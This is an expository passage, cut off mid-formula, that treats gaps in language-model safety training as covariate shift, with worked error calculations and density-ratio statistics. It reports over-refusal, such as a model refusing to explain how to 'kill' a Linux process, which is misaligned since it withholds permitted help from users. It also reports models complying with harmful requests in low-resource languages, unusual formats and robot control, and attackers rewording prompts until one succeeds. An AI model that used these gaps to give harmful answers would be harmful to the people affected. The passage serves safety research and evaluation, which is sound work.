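# Covariate shift as a formal account of gaps in safety training coverage

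## How safety training works and why its coverage matters

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. It works best on requests that resemble the training examples. A model that declines a request in English may carry out the same request in Swahili, and one that declines to describe a dangerous act in a chat window may still perform it with a robot arm. One explanation is that the safety examples left out some kinds of input that the model can handle.

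Gaps in safety training coverage closely resemble what statisticians call covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes between training and use while the correct output for each input stays the same. The comparison is natural because a harmful request is harmful in any language. It also makes a good deal of mathematics available, much of it from domain adaptation, the study of learning from one distribution of data in order to perform well on another. It is harder to say whether that mathematics predicts anything about refusals that the plain explanation does not.

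### From web text to a chat model

A chat model starts out as a base model. Developers pretrain it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting its parameters so that it assigns high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. This objective does not require the model to answer questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It began with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and other scraps of web page.

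Supervised fine-tuning teaches the pretrained model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts with good responses, put each pair into a fixed template that marks who is speaking, and continue training with the same next-token objective, usually counting errors only on the response. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model behind the classic three-step recipe, used roughly 10,000 such examples, and Lambert puts the useful number today at around a million. Safety examples have the same format, pairing a harmful prompt with a response that declines. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) itemizes the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples of the open model Olmo 3, of which 10,957 come from the safety set CoCoNot.

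Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a judge compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Each record holds a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. Developers first use these records to fit a reward model, which gives any response a score $r(x,y)$. It models the probability that the judge prefers $y_c$ as $\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model then writes responses to more prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. When a prompt is unlike any the judges saw, the reward model's score is also an extrapolation.

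Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, uses the same pairs and skips the separate reward model. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ after the prompt, and $p_0(y)$ the probability that a frozen reference copy gives to it. The gain of a response is $g(y)=\log\big(p(y)/p_0(y)\big)$, and for each pair DPO minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c)-g(y_r)\,]\big),$$

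where $\beta$ sets how closely the two models must stay together. The loss falls when the chosen response gains more probability, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. Human judges are optional. For part of the Olmo 3 preference data, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones.

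Training recipes have since added more stages. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report covers pretraining, two more stages of base training, then fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. By 2026, some developers were training ten or more specialist models and distilling them into one. Safety data, the prompts and responses that teach a model when to refuse, still come mostly as the kinds of examples and pairs described above. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) format them as triples of a prompt, a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

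In real data sets, the labels "chosen" and "rejected" don't always mean safe and unsafe. Kumar and colleagues used a model to check two popular public sets. It classed 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe, because "chosen" there meant only the safer of two. It classed 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe, because "rejected" there often meant less helpful. The way responses are generated can also reduce coverage. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) draws both responses from the fine-tuned model itself, and most harmful prompts then yield no pair because the model never complies with them. The remaining pairs come from prompts where it still sometimes does.

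### Refusal and over-refusal

Over-refusal is declining to do what a harmless prompt asks. The best-known cases come from 2023, when Llama 2's chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, on the grounds that ending any process or life form is wrong. Lambert blames the choice of data and the deployment settings, such as the standing instructions a model receives, more than the training method.

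Training a model to answer fewer harmful prompts tends to make it refuse more harmless ones, and vice versa. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, one model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts after fine-tuning on example responses alone. Adding direct preference optimization (DPO) lowered this to 11.0%. Both versions refused every harmful prompt in the test, so the refusal rate on harmful prompts alone would not have shown the improvement.

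*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the harm gap to measure whether a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. The harm gap is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless prompts matched to them by theme. On ordinary text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.82. With the same prompts in an unusual text format, it refused 99% of both, a gap of zero. The model refused more of the harmful prompts in that format, but it no longer distinguished them from the harmless ones.

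### Distributions, support and average error

A probability distribution over prompts assigns each possible prompt a probability between 0 and 1, and these probabilities add up to 1. Let $P$ be the source distribution, from which the safety data come, and $Q$ the target distribution, used to judge the model's refusals, for example the distribution of prompts it receives in deployment. For inputs in a continuous space, such as the vectors a model computes from text, a single point usually has probability zero. The distribution is then described by a density, a function whose integral over a region gives the probability of that region.

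The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. An input can be in the support and still be unlikely to appear in a sample. If one prompt in a million under $P$ is of a particular kind, a sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of containing any of that kind.

Now let $\ell(f,x)$ be 1 if model $f$ errs on prompt $x$, by answering a harmful one or refusing a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. The average error under $P$ weights each prompt by its probability,

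$$R_P(f)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ell(f,x),$$

and $R_Q(f)$ is the same sum with $Q$ in place of $P$.

The choice of weights can greatly change the average error. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with plenty of web text and 43.9% in languages with very little, so their error rates were 12.1% and 56.1%. If 99% of harmful prompts arrive in the first group of languages, the average error is 0.99 × 12.1% + 0.01 × 56.1%, or about 12.5%. With an even split, it is 34.1%. Only the mix of languages differs between the two cases, while the models and the right answer to every prompt stay the same.

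Ordinary learning theory does not reach this problem. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, it assumes that training and test examples come from one distribution, and it controls the difference between the error on the training sample, $\hat R_P(f)$, and the average error $R_P(f)$. The error in deployment has one more part:

$$R_Q(f)=\hat R_P(f)+\big[R_P(f)-\hat R_P(f)\big]+\big[R_Q(f)-R_P(f)\big].$$

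More safety data from the same source shrinks the first bracket. It need not do anything for the second.

### The informal hypothesis

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces failures of safety training to two causes. The first is competing objectives, a conflict between a model's training to be helpful and its training to be safe. The second is mismatched generalization, the hypothesis that safety training generalizes less widely than capability training. As Zhang and colleagues restate this hypothesis, a model can still understand an input that falls outside the distribution its safety training covered.

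The coverage gap is the set of inputs that a model handles competently and that are rare or absent in its safety data. Both conditions are necessary, so a prompt the model cannot read is not in the gap. Zhang and colleagues found that Mistral-7B refused every prompt, harmful or harmless, in one text format that it could not decode. They set the result aside as a reading failure.

Language is the most studied kind of gap. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that safety learned in English does not transfer reliably. It is less clear what happens inside the models. Aziz and colleagues took the direction in a model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts in well-resourced languages, and found that it still separates them in other languages. However, harmful prompts in those other languages score lower along this direction,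 so they less often reach the range associated with refusal. This fits the hypothesis closely, since the information is present but the refusal is missing. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion on a similar question. It finds that prompts in low-resource languages are only weakly connected to the English safety representations, though it describes its evidence as correlational.

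A new setting can matter as much as a new language. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven frontier models five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, and changed only the means of acting. The models refused 73% of the requests as text and between 18% and 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. Part of this drop is not a coverage gap, because the models often failed to recognize an object from the camera images. But when they also had a written list of the objects, they still refused only 18% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol refused to stab a baby doll in every text sample but attempted it in every robot trial with the list. Each task had a single wording and the samples were small, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact rates.

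Giving a model software tools is a milder version of the same change. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all eight models tested refused less when they acted through tools. Part of the drop appeared as soon as the harmful action was available, before any instruction to take it. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) counts only requests that the model had already refused in chat, to distinguish refusals that fail to transfer from a general reluctance to refuse.

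Safety training sometimes generalizes to situations it didn't cover. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), training a model to respect the limits of its authorization carried over to new wordings of the limit, and from one overall allowance to separate allowances for each account. The model also used the extra permission when its limit was raised, so blanket caution cannot explain the result.

### What a formal version should supply

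The hypothesis is hard to refute as it stands. If the main evidence that a prompt lay outside the safety data is that the model failed to refuse it, any result fits the hypothesis, because researchers decide whether the prompt was covered only after seeing the response. A formal version needs a measure of the gap between $P$ and $Q$ that researchers can compute from the prompts alone, before testing whether the model refuses them.

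A formal account should also predict a failure rate, or at least an upper bound on one. In the languages with little web text, Gemma-2-9B refused 70.3% of harmful prompts, Llama-3.1-8B 32.5% and Qwen2.5-7B 28.8%. All three rates are lower than in English, but knowing only that does not help a developer decide whether a model is fit for release in Amharic. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren et al., 2026), a survey of language model theory, still lists the mathematical bounds of safety guarantees among the field's open challenges.

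The hardest part is specifying when refusals should transfer, because transfer depends on more than the inputs. Lambert describes an experiment in which models learned to follow directions through city streets given as north and east, and were then tested on directions given as left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the unfamiliar version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. The task changed in the same way for both, so the difference came from the training method.

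How well safety training generalizes may also depend on the behaviour being taught. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, studied a simple class of control problems and proved that in many cases the rule that maps a task to its best safe solution has a higher Lipschitz constant than the rule that maps it to its best solution without safety requirements. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input, and a rule with a high one is generally harder to learn from a limited set of tasks. In their experiments, which included a language model agent working with customer records, imitating a safe teacher was about as easy as imitating an unsafe one on the training tasks but considerably harder on new ones. Both learners trained on the same tasks, so a theory based only on which inputs the training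 covered would predict no difference between them.

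## Stating the coverage gap as a covariate shift problem

Statisticians call the inputs to a prediction problem covariates, hence the name covariate shift. The term goes back to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). One of its applications was sample surveys, in which the people who answer often differ from the population as a whole. With $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct output, $P$ for the source distribution and $Q$ for the target distribution, the definition is

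$$P(x)\neq Q(x)\quad\text{and}\quad P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x).$$

The mix of inputs changes, but the probability $P(y\mid x)$ that $y$ is the correct output for input $x$ does not.

For refusals, $x$ is everything the model reads before it answers, including the prompt and any standing instructions from a developer. The output $y$ is what the safety policy requires, either "refuse" or "comply". Real policies also allow partial answers, but two outcomes are enough to state the problem. As before, $P$ describes the safety data and $Q$ the prompts in deployment. A separate function, $f$, describes what the model does, so a model can refuse a request in English and carry it out in Swahili even though $y$ is "refuse" in both cases.

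Developers largely create the source distribution themselves. Kumar and colleagues checked 92,840 public preference pairs and kept only those that contrasted a safe chosen response with an unsafe rejected one. Every such filter changes $P$. In his opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey distinguishes covariate shift, which results when a filter depends only on the input, from sample selection bias, which results when it also depends on the correct output and can distort the rule itself. For example, if a team discards the borderline prompts that its annotators judge harmless, all the remaining borderline prompts have the label "refuse", and a model that learns from them will refuse too much.

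Covariate shift does harm only when a model is wrong about some inputs and those inputs become more common. In Storkey's example, a model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer from past smoking habits. A public smoking ban may change how many people smoke heavily, but not the risk for someone with given habits, so a model with the right risk for every level of smoking needs no correction. In the same way, a model that had learned the whole safety policy would apply it in any language. Shift causes refusal failures only where the model has learned something that matches the policy on the safety data but differs from it elsewhere.

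### Why the gap needs three distributions

The textbook problem has one source and one target. A chat model has two sources, because it learns its abilities mostly from pretraining text and its refusals mostly from safety data. Let $D$ be the distribution of pretraining text. The coverage gap is then the set of prompts with high density under $D$ and low density under $P$,

$$G=\{x : D(x)\ge a\ \text{ and }\ P(x)\le b\},$$

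where researchers choose the thresholds $a$ and $b$.

The condition on $D$ excludes prompts the model cannot read. Using only $P$ and $Q$, we could not distinguish an unreadable cipher from Swahili the model can read when both are rare in the safety data and occur in deployment.

The definition of $G$ does not involve the target distribution $Q$, but how much the gap matters depends on $Q(G)$, the share of deployment prompts that fall inside $G$. A developer can lower that share without retraining the model, for instance by blocking prompts in languages missing from the safety data.

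The definition cannot be applied to the exact wording of long prompts, because almost every prompt of more than a few dozen words is unique and appears in neither the pretraining text nor the safety data. The densities have to describe kinds of prompts instead, such as those in one language, format or subject, and the result depends on how finely researchers divide them. For example, if a user asks in Swahili for help with a phishing email, the safety data may lack the language but probably include the subject.

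High pretraining density is also only a proxy for competence. A model that has seen a cipher's rule explained may be able to read the cipher even if it rarely appears in web text. A more direct check is to give the model harmless tasks in the same format and see whether it completes them.

### A worked example

Suppose prompts come in three kinds, with the invented shares and error rates below. The last two columns show each error rate multiplied by the share of prompts.

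| Kind of prompt | Share of safety data | Share of deployment | Error rate | Part of safety-data error | Part of deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 90% | 60% | 2% | 1.80% | 1.20% |
| Other languages | 9.9% | 30% | 10% | 0.99% | 3.00% |
| Unusual formats | 0.1% | 10% | 60% | 0.06% | 6.00% |
| All prompts | 100% | 100% | | 2.85% | 10.20% |

The same model has an average error of about 2.9% on the safety distribution and 10.2% in deployment. Writing $e_g$ for the error rate on prompts of kind $g$, the difference is

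$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=\sum_g \big(Q_g-P_g\big)\,e_g .$$

Unusual formats account for 5.9 of the 7.35 percentage points. If the three error rates were equal, the sum would be zero no matter how much the mix changed.

A test set from the source distribution would hardly show the problem. Among 1,000 such prompts, an average of one has an unusual format, and there is a 37% chance that none does. The source average is also a poor guide to what to improve. Halving the error on plain English lowers the source average by almost a third, to 1.95%, but lowers the deployment error only to 9.6%. Halving the error on unusual formats barely changes the source average, which becomes 2.82%, but lowers the deployment error to 7.2%.

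The calculation assumes that each kind of prompt has the same error rate in both distributions. If the "other languages" in the safety data were mostly French and Spanish, while many users wrote in Amharic, 10% would underestimate the error rate for other languages in deployment. The calculation also takes the 60% error rate as given. Covariate shift explains why a high error rate on a rare kind of prompt raises the overall error rate once that kind becomes common. Mismatched generalization is the further claim that the error rate is high because such prompts were rare in training. With 10,000 safety prompts, only about ten would have had an unusual format. That is suggestive, but the calculation would give the same result if the 60% had some other cause.

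### When the right answer changes

Covariate shift fits best when only the wording of a request changes, since the right answer then usually stays the same. A study that translates a fixed list of harmful prompts assumes by design that the right answer is the same in every language.

Concept shift is a change in the correct output for the same input, so that $P(y\mid x)\neq Q(y\mid x)$. It can happen when a company revises its policy after its staff have written the safety data. It can also happen when the users differ, since a question about the lethal dose of a medicine may call for a full answer to a nurse and a more careful one to a child. The correct output can also depend on the setting. Explaining how to wipe a disk is ordinary technical help, but an agent with access to a hospital's servers should often decline to wipe one.

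Concept shift is harder to repair than covariate shift. If the right answer differs between source and target on a share $\delta$ of deployment prompts, a model that follows the old rule perfectly errs on exactly that share. More source examples only reinforce the old rule, and some of the existing safety data are now wrong. Under covariate shift, every old example remains correct, but there are too few examples for some kinds of deployment prompt.

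Some apparent concept shift disappears when $x$ includes more of the context. If the model can read that the user is a nurse, the nurse's question and the child's question are different inputs and can have different fixed answers. The same is true of one request made under two policies, if the model can read the current policy. Including this context makes coverage harder, because the safety data have to include combinations of request, user, policy and setting instead of requests alone. This approach also fails when the model can't see the relevant fact, such as the age of an anonymous user.

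There is good evidence that judgements of harm vary with culture. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety data sets that reported both the demographics and the countries of their raters. They grouped countries with similar answers to the World Values Survey into zones. In six of the eight sets, a rater's zone helped predict safety ratings even after they accounted for demographics such as age, gender and ethnicity. They estimate that roughly 10% of items would probably pass as safe without raters from the relevant cultures.

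These results are consistent with cultures sharing some of their rules. On average, cultural zone accounted for about 5% of the variation between raters, about as much as demographics did. Many of the items also concern offensive language, stereotypes or images, and people might differ more on those than on help with making weapons. Still, if the right answer differed on a tenth of the prompts in some market, a model with no errors under the original rule would have a 10% error rate there, about the same as the total deployment error in the worked example.

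Language and culture often change together, so the two kinds of shift are hard to separate. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark of images and text, cites earlier work on hateful memes in five languages, in which annotators from five countries differed substantially and the models agreed most closely with the Americans. A translated English prompt tests only the change of language, while prompts written by speakers of another language may also raise subjects on which their norms differ. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) warns that safety data rely heavily on similar, often Western, annotators. If so, a model could reproduce its training labels in every country and still fail by local standards.

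*PluriHarms* (2026) contrasts the traditional approach to disagreement between annotators, which averages it out as noise, with a pluralist approach, which preserves it as evidence of real differences in values. Under the traditional approach, each prompt has one right label that raters report imperfectly, so the covariate shift account still holds. Under the pluralist approach, the label depends on whose judgement counts.

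Both can be true of the same data set. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, treat each annotator as a separate function from text to "safe" or "unsafe" and examine why the functions differ. Some annotators misunderstand the task, for example by rating the user's prompt instead of the response. Some disagreements come from a vague policy, such as a ban on offensive language that leaves open whether a teacher may quote it. Others reflect different values. An annotator's mistake does not change the right answer, and a vague policy does not fully define one, so only a difference in values gives a clear case of concept shift. Oesterling and colleagues found systematic differences between demographic groups in a set of rated chatbot conversations. They also accept that vagueness and values are often hard to separate, because clarifying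 a policy requires moral choices.

Automated labels can add shifts of their own. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which a DeepSeek model judged an agent that had retrieved and paraphrased material from a public health website. The model returned "safe" in all three runs under the original policy, and again after the policy was rewritten in the passive voice. The verdict became "unsafe" when the researchers replaced words in the policy with synonyms or moved an exception to the front. None of these rewrites changed the policy's meaning. The different labels would look like concept shift, even though only the measurement had changed.

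Much of the dispute depends on how $y$ is defined. If $y$ is what the developer's written policy requires, a community's disagreement does not change it, though it may be a good reason to change the policy. This definition is the natural choice for studying whether safety training worked as its designers intended, and it makes covariate shift a reasonable assumption. If $y$ is what the people affected would judge harmful, the assumption is false for part of the target distribution. A regulator deciding whether a model is acceptable in a particular country may well care more about the second definition.

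### When harmful prompts become more or less common

Label shift is a change in how often each correct output occurs, while the inputs that go with each output keep the same distribution. In symbols, $P(y)\neq Q(y)$ and $P(x\mid y)=Q(x\mid y)$. Label shift is likely in safety training because developers deliberately collect many harmful prompts, while most users of a general assistant probably send few.

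If the policy settles the right answer from the prompt alone, label shift is also a case of covariate shift, since the prompts change in frequency and each keeps its answer. The two come apart when the answer depends on something the prompt leaves open, such as the user's purpose. Imagine a question about locks that is nine times as common among people planning a burglary as among everyone else. When half of all requests are harmful, 90% of the people who ask it have a harmful purpose. When 1% are harmful, the figure is about 8%, because

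$$\frac{9\times 0.01}{9\times 0.01+1\times 0.99}\approx 0.083 .$$

The wording is identical, but refusing makes sense in the first case and is much harder to defend in the second.

Storkey describes the standard correction for deliberately rebalanced data, which is to reweight the model's output probabilities to undo the known imbalance. Practitioners often skip this step, and he points out that skipping it amounts to a choice about how bad each kind of error is. With an 8% chance of harm, refusing is still right if answering a burglar is more than 11 times as bad as turning away an innocent person. Some over-refusal may therefore reflect an implicit judgment about which error is worse.

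### Links between types of shift and safety problems

The most systematic attempt to connect these categories to safety is *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a survey that compares formal definitions from the two fields. In some cases, a method for handling a shift also serves a safety goal. In others, the two definitions reduce to each other, so each field can use the other's methods.

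| Type of shift in the survey | What changes | Linked safety topic |
|---|---|---|
| Individual selection bias (covariate shift) | How often inputs occur | Data pruning, as a way to widen access to research |
| Group selection bias | The shares of particular groups of inputs | Equal error rates across groups |
| Environmental change | The link between an incidental feature and the right output | Fairness, interpretability, inner alignment, backdoor attacks |
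| Content change | The correlations among features of the input | Interpretability |
| Generalized label shift | How often outputs occur, while some feature keeps its distribution for each output | Fairness, as equal error rates for each true outcome |
| Open-set label shift | The target contains outputs absent from the source | Estimates of the model's uncertainty |

The survey connects covariate shift to data pruning, not to refusals. Data pruning is training on a small part of a data set to save computing power, with the pruned set as the source and the full set as the target. Liu and colleagues count this as a safety topic because lower computing requirements let more people study advanced models. Group selection bias is closer to the coverage gap, and the worked example above is an instance of it. Training to reduce average error on the source gives most weight to the largest groups,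 which in the example means plain English.

The survey's example of a safety training failure falls under environmental change. A model that learns mainly from multiple-choice safety questions may associate safe answers with a particular style, and then respond unsafely to open-ended questions. Liu and colleagues treat this as a failure of inner alignment, a mismatch between the objective developers train for and the one the model learns.

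Covariate shift and this kind of shortcut are compatible explanations. Covariate shift describes how open-ended questions were rare during training and became common later. The shortcut is a cue the model learned from the training data, which matched the policy on the training questions but not elsewhere. According to the survey, such false correlations generally arise from group selection bias. Covariate shift alone does not identify the cue, while the shortcut account makes the testable prediction that refusals will fail when the cue is missing, even on prompts that otherwise closely resemble the safety data.

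### When an attacker chooses the target

The deployment shares in the worked example were fixed. Someone who wants a harmful answer can try several prompts, see which ones work and send more like them, so the target now depends on the model. The relevant quantity is no longer the average error under one distribution but the largest average error over every distribution the attacker could choose,

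$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} R_Q(f),$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of available targets.

Since $R_Q(f)$ is a weighted average, the attacker does best by putting all the weight on the worst prompts. Sending only prompts in unusual formats raises the error in the example from 10.2% to 60%, and sending only the particular prompts that fail raises it to 100%. These error rates don't depend on how often ordinary users write in those formats. Many methods for covariate shift rely on a sample of inputs from the target distribution, which a developer cannot collect before the attacker has chosen which prompts to send.

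An unrestricted attacker makes this measure useless for comparing models, because a single failing prompt produces a score of 100%. Practical versions limit what the attacker can do. In a chapter of the collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis let an adversary delete up to a fixed number of features from each input, such as telltale words in a spam email. They trained a classifier to perform as well as possible under the most damaging deletions. Their classifier beat a standard one on spam and handwritten digits when features were missing. They concede that a real spammer may not know the filter well enough to choose the most damaging deletions, but their approach does not require guessing which features will disappear.

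Another option is to divide the prompts into groups and minimize the highest error rate among them. In the worked example, that would direct training towards unusual formats even though they are only 0.1% of the safety data. The basic method requires someone to define the groups in advance, so an attacker can look for a format that nobody listed. Liu and colleagues note that newer variants search for error-prone groups automatically, but that accuracy on the worst group still often falls below the average.

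Engineering standards distinguish safety from security. According to Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, safety hazards come from causes such as natural disturbances, while security hazards come from people who exploit a system on purpose. Machine learning papers often use "safety" for both. An average over realistic prompts is a suitable measure of risk for the Swahili speaker who receives dangerous advice without trying to bypass any safeguards, but it can badly understate the risk from someone who keeps trying. If each rewording of a request had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 rewordings would be about 64%. Real attempts are not independent. Rewordings of one request may all fail for the same reason, which lowers the figure, and an attacker who learns from each refusal can raise it.

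## Density ratios and the cost of rare inputs

When the target distribution is fixed, a developer can estimate the deployment error from the safety data alone. The method is to count each error on the safety data more or less heavily, depending on how common that prompt is in deployment. The weight is the density ratio, $w(x)=Q(x)/P(x)$, which measures how much more probable an input is under the target distribution than under the source distribution. Multiplying and dividing by $P(x)$ in the definition of the target error gives

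$$R_Q(f)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\ell(f,x)=\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\ell(f,x)=\sum_x P(x)\,w(x)\,\ell(f,x).$$

The target error is therefore the source error with each prompt weighted by its density ratio. The derivation assumes covariate shift, so that a response counts as an error in deployment exactly when it would in the safety data. It also requires $P(x)>0$ wherever $Q(x)>0$, to avoid dividing by zero.

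In the worked example with three kinds of prompt, the weights are 0.60/0.90 ≈ 0.67 for plain English, 0.30/0.099 ≈ 3 for other languages and 0.10/0.001 = 100 for unusual formats. Multiplying these by the three parts of the safety-data error (1.80%, 0.99% and 0.06%) gives 1.2%, 3.0% and 6.0%, which add up to the deployment error of 10.2%.

Importance weighting applies the same idea to a finite sample. Given prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from the source, the estimate is

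$$\hat R_w(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell(f,x_i).$$

The weighted error equals the target error on average over many samples. A developer can use it to evaluate a finished model or train a model to minimize it, as Shimodaira proposed in 2000 for the log-likelihood. Both uses require knowing the weights, which the example assumes.

### What a reweighted sample is worth

The weighted estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one sample. Because $\ell$ is either 0 or 1, its variance is

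$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat R_w(f)\big)=\frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_x P(x)\,w(x)^2\,\ell(f,x)-R_Q(f)^2\Big].$$

The variance of the estimate depends on the squares of the weights, so a few prompts with large weights can account for most of it. With 10,000 safety prompts, the estimate in the example has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points around the true 10.2%. An estimate from 10,000 deployment prompts would have a standard error of 0.3 points. Nearly all of the extra noise comes from the unusual formats, where each failure adds a percentage point to the estimate.

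Effective sample size is the number of target examples that a reweighted source sample is worth. The usual formula depends on the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far $Q$ is from $P$:

$$\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x\frac{(Q(x)-P(x))^2}{P(x)},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P)}.$$

The denominator $1+\chi^2$ equals the average squared weight under the source. In the example it is 0.4 + 0.9 + 10 = 11.3, and the unusual formats contribute the 10. The 10,000 safety prompts are therefore worth about 880 deployment prompts.

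*Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) motivates this formula with an error bound. For any quantity between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of a closely related estimate, which rescales the weights to sum to 1, is at most $4(1+\chi^2)/n$. The bound is useless unless $n$ exceeds $1+\chi^2$. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proves a partial converse, that a sample size of roughly $\chi^2$ is necessary for accuracy across a broad class of quantities.

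*A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) makes the general point that the formula describes a worst case over many possible quantities, so it can mislead about any particular one. In the example, the plain weighted estimate from the 10,000 safety prompts is only about as precise as an estimate from 150 deployment prompts, because the model's errors are concentrated where the weights are largest. If the error rates were reversed, with 60% on plain English and 2% on unusual formats, the same sample would be as precise as about 6,300 deployment prompts. Mismatched generalization predicts the unfavourable case, in which errors are most frequent on the kinds of prompt that are rarest in training.

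Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, go further and argue that the derivation of the standard formula involves too many approximations for it to count even as a reasonable approximation. The formula can also mislead in practice because developers usually compute it from the weights in their own sample. As *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains, this version rescales the weights to add up to 1 and takes the inverse of the sum of their squares. Suppose a sample of 1,000 safety prompts contains no unusual formats, which has a 37% chance of happening. All the weights in the sample are then 0.67 or 3, and the calculation gives an effective sample size of about 620, when the correct figure is 88. The estimate is highest when the sample contains none of the rare prompts.

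The effective sample size also shrinks quickly when prompts differ in many ways at once. If a prompt has 20 independent features, and the shift in each one alone gives $1+\chi^2=1.5$, the combined value is $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, and 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of about three. Real features of prompts are correlated, so this is only an illustration, but it explains why researchers rarely apply density ratios to the full text of a prompt.

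### What ten examples can establish

Suppose a developer holds the ten or so safety prompts in unusual formats out of training, tests a model on them and finds no failures. If the trials are independent, a model with failure rate $p$ passes all ten with probability $(1-p)^{10}$. This probability is still 5% when $p=1-0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score is compatible with failing on about a quarter of such prompts. Since unusual formats make up 10% of deployment, they could add 2.6 percentage points to the deployment error, although the weighted estimate of their contribution would be zero.

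To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the developer needs to test about 300 prompts in unusual formats without seeing a failure. The developer would have to sample about 300,000 prompts at random from the source distribution to get that many, so writing 300 on purpose takes much less work. Reweighting cannot replace these new prompts, because it changes how much each existing example counts without adding information about the formats.

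Reweighting may also do little in training. If a model already answers all ten prompts correctly, its error on them is zero, and multiplying that error by 100 leaves it at zero. Weights matter more for a model that has to compromise, such as a small classifier that cannot be right on both plain English and unusual formats. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) point out simple cases where reweighting fails. They also prove guarantees for weights with no upper limit, if the average squared weight is finite.

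### When the ratio is infinite

If a kind of prompt occurs in deployment but has zero probability under the source, its density ratio is infinite and the identity no longer holds. The weighted source error then accounts for only part of the target error:

$$R_Q(f)=\sum_{x:\,P(x)>0}P(x)\,w(x)\,\ell(f,x)+\sum_{x:\,P(x)=0}Q(x)\,\ell(f,x).$$

No amount of safety data can determine the last term. If the source in the example never produced unusual formats, the first two kinds of prompt would contribute 4.2%, and prompts in unusual formats could contribute anything from 0 to 10%. A developer could conclude only that the deployment error lies between 4.2% and 14.2%.

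A finite sample can't show whether a missing kind of prompt has zero probability or just wasn't drawn. Whether the ratio is infinite also depends, like the coverage gap, on how finely researchers divide prompts. Density ratios are computed separately for each kind of prompt, so they don't account for anything a model could infer about Swahili phishing requests from English ones. The two results below each relax that restriction by assuming something about how the right answers on different prompts are related.

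### Learning from nearby examples

A learner may not need examples at a point if it has enough examples close by. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, turn this into a measure of overlap called the transfer exponent, $\gamma$. Let $B(x,r)$ be the ball of all inputs within distance $r$ of $x$, and let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between any two inputs. A source and target have transfer exponent $\gamma$ if some constant $C$ between 0 and 1 satisfies

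$$P(B(x,r))\;\ge\;C\left(\frac{r}{\Delta}\right)^{\gamma}Q(B(x,r))$$

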